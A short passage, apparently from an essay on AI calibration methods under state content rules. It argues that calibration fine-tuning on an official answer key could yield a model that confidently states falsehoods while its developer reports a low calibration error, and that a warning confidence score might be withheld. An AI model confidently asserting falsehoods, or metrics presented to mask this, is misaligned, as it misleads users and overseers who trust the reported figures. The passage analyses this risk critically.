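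CFT could correct the answers only if the developer trains the model on the true ones, which a content rule may forbid. If the answer key follows the official account, CFT would calibrate the model to that account. The developer could then report a low ECE for a model that confidently states falsehoods, so anyone relying on that figure needs to know who wrote the answer key.

Recall Rewrite would probably conflict with the content rule too. If the base model can accurately report what happened, its answers would contradict the official claims, and the method would delete those claims from the training data. If filtering had already removed the facts from the base model's training text, the probing test would have nothing to compare the official claims with.

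A developer who can't change the answers could still have the model judge them afterwards, as Casademunt and colleagues did with Qwen3, and show the result as a separate confidence score. The score could warn readers about a false answer, but a developer bound by the content rule might not be allowed to display it.
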